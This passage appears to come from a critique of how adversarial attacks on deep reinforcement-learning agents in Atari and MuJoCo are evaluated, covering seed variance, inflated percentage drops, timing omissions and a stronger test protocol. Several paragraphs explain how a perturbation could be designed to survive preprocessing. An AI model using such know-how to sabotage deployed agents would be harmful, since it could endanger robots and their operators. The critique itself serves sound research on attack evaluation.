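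Even a thousand independent matches against one agent are weak evidence about other agents. Training starts from random weights and involves random choices, so the same algorithm can produce networks with different weaknesses. In the tests on simulated robot arms, success rates under attack varied between training seeds by about 35 percentage points for two of the learning methods. Defeating the only agent tested gives a lower bound of 5% on the share of trained agents the attack would defeat, and defeating five out of five gives a lower bound of 55%.

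Agarwal and colleagues show that a few training runs can give misleading results. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small samples from the results. Published medians, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far from what they expected from the full set of runs, and may have ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order. Comparing medians reliably took about 50 to 100 runs, while most researchers use 3 to 10. The study measured how well agents learn, so these numbers don't apply directly to attacks, which often have much larger effects.

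Testing a single agent is the right approach when the adversary wants to sabotage one particular robot. The attack doesn't have to work on other robots, and an adversary with a copy of the robot's network can check beforehand whether it works on this one. But results from one agent are not enough to support a general claim about DQN or PPO agents.

Another problem is that researchers often train many adversaries and report the strongest. Machado and colleagues warn that the best score found during training is a biased estimate and call for a second, independent evaluation. This bias is probably small on Walker2d. If 50 equally strong adversaries each played 50 episodes with PA-AD's standard deviation of 130, luck alone would make the best one look about 40 points stronger than it was, compared with a reported return of 804.

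### Percentages depend on the floor

Papers often convert returns into a percentage drop, which requires choosing a floor:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{R_{\text{normal}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{normal}}-R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Wang and colleagues report that their attack on DreamerV3 reduced the Pong return by 85.71%, from 21 to 3. This percentage treats zero as the lowest possible return. Pong's lowest return is actually −21, so the attack achieved 43% of the possible reduction. By the paper's calculation, a 21–0 defeat would be a drop of 200%. The 85.71% figure makes the attack look almost total, even though the agent was still winning.

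Measuring the drop in reward against a floor of zero follows an established convention, and zero is a sensible floor for games such as Freeway, where scores can't be negative. It also seems reasonable for the walking task, where the return fell by 26%, from 952 to 704. If anything, that figure is too low, because the attack began at step 200 of 1,000, by which time an agent earning reward at an even pace would have collected about 190 points. On that assumption, the attack removed about 33% of the reward still available.

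For Walker2d in MuJoCo, no minimum return is obviously the right one for calculating percentage drops. PA-AD reduces the return from 4,472 to 804, which is 82% of the possible drop if the worst outcome is an immediate fall with a return near zero. If an adversary could make the robot walk backward for a return of −1,000, the same result would be 67% of the possible drop. Reporting raw returns avoids having to choose a minimum.

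### What the stopwatch left out

Tekgul and Marchal measured 0.027 ms for universal perturbations, which is the time taken to add numbers to an image already in the computer's memory. The figure understates how long an attack would take, because it leaves out intercepting the signal and sending it on in a form the victim accepts.

The omission may not matter much. Adding UAP-O's pattern leaves about 16.27 ms of the Pong budget for intercepting and delivering the frame, which is about 600 times as long as the addition takes. FGSM would leave about 15 ms. The timings also understate one advantage of UAP-O, because a device on the cable could add its pattern to each pixel as it passed, whereas FGSM can't start until the whole frame has arrived.

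The patterns in UAP-S and OSFW(U) differ from frame to frame, so the adversary also has to know which frame the victim will store first. An adversary who started at a random moment would have a one-in-four chance of aligning the patterns. In a simulator, the alignment is automatic.

Even a delay that fits within the budget might lower the victim's return, because the victim acts on older frames. An experimenter could mistake this drop for an effect of the perturbation. A control test in which the same equipment intercepts and forwards every frame unchanged would measure the effect of the delay alone.

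The reported times are also averages, measured on a workstation with 24 processor cores and a separate graphics processor. A small device hidden near a camera would be slower, and its occasional long delays would matter more than its average. Machado and colleagues mention environments that don't wait for the agent, as with real robots, and that can have unpredictable communication delays. They note as a drawback that results then depend on the hardware, but supporting a claim about real-time attacks also requires measuring that dependence.

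### Where the perturbation enters

CopyCAT seems to alter each frame after preprocessing has shrunk it, as Tekgul and Marchal's attacks do, although Hussenot and colleagues describe it as an attack on raw observations. They report that an FGSM perturbation with a bound of 0.03 would have a length of 2.52. Changing $N$ values by 0.03 each gives a length of $0.03\sqrt N$, so $N$ must be 7,056. That matches a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, whereas a full-size colour frame has 100,800 values.

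By working on the small image, the adversary avoids losses from shrinking and rounding. About five original pixels contribute to each small one, so shrinking a full-size frame tends to blur fine patterns. A full-size frame also normally stores whole grey levels. A bound of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so in practice the adversary could change each value by at most 2 levels, or 0.0078. Tekgul and Marchal describe UAP-O as effective from 0.006 upward, so it might still work. But UAP-S and UAP-O change many pixels by much less than the bound, and rounding would erase any change smaller than half a level. OSFW(U) would lose less because it changes nearly every pixel by the full bound.

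An adversary who knew the victim's preprocessing could compensate for much of this. Converting a frame to greyscale and the common ways of shrinking it are all weighted averages, so the adversary can include both steps in the gradient calculation and design the pattern for the full-size frame. Changing only some of the full-size pixels that contribute to a pixel in the shrunken frame could change that pixel by a fraction of a grey level.

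Another common preprocessing step would hardly affect a fixed pattern. Many Atari agents merge two successive frames $a$ and $b$ by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, because some objects appear only in every other frame. If the adversary adds the same $r$ to both, then

$$\max(a+r,\,b+r)=\max(a,b)+r,$$

and the pattern passes through unchanged, provided no pixel is already fully black or white. A perturbation that changes from frame to frame has no such guarantee. The injection point may therefore matter less for universal perturbations than for FGSM, but only a test on full-size frames would show it.

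### What a stronger test would report

To test a claim about Pong agents in general convincingly, experimenters would train at least ten victims with the same algorithm and play at least 59 matches against each, with sticky actions on. They would publish every score, as Agarwal and colleagues urge for all such work, and state how many matches reached −21 and how many the victim won. If the attack involved training or tuning, they would choose the final version and then run new matches. Ten victims would support a lower bound of only 74% on the share of agents that the attack can defeat, but the results would also show whether its success rate varied between victims.

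The adversary would add the perturbation to full-size, 8-bit frames while the game ran at 60 frames per second without waiting for it. The report would give the delay between a frame's arrival and its delivery, including the slowest cases and any missed frames. It would also give the victim's score when the equipment passed frames on unchanged.

Training several victim agents for one game need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five training runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days, or roughly four GPU-days per agent. At that rate, training ten Pong victims would take about 40 GPU-days. The matches would take longer than in an ordinary simulator test, because the game would have to run at its real speed.
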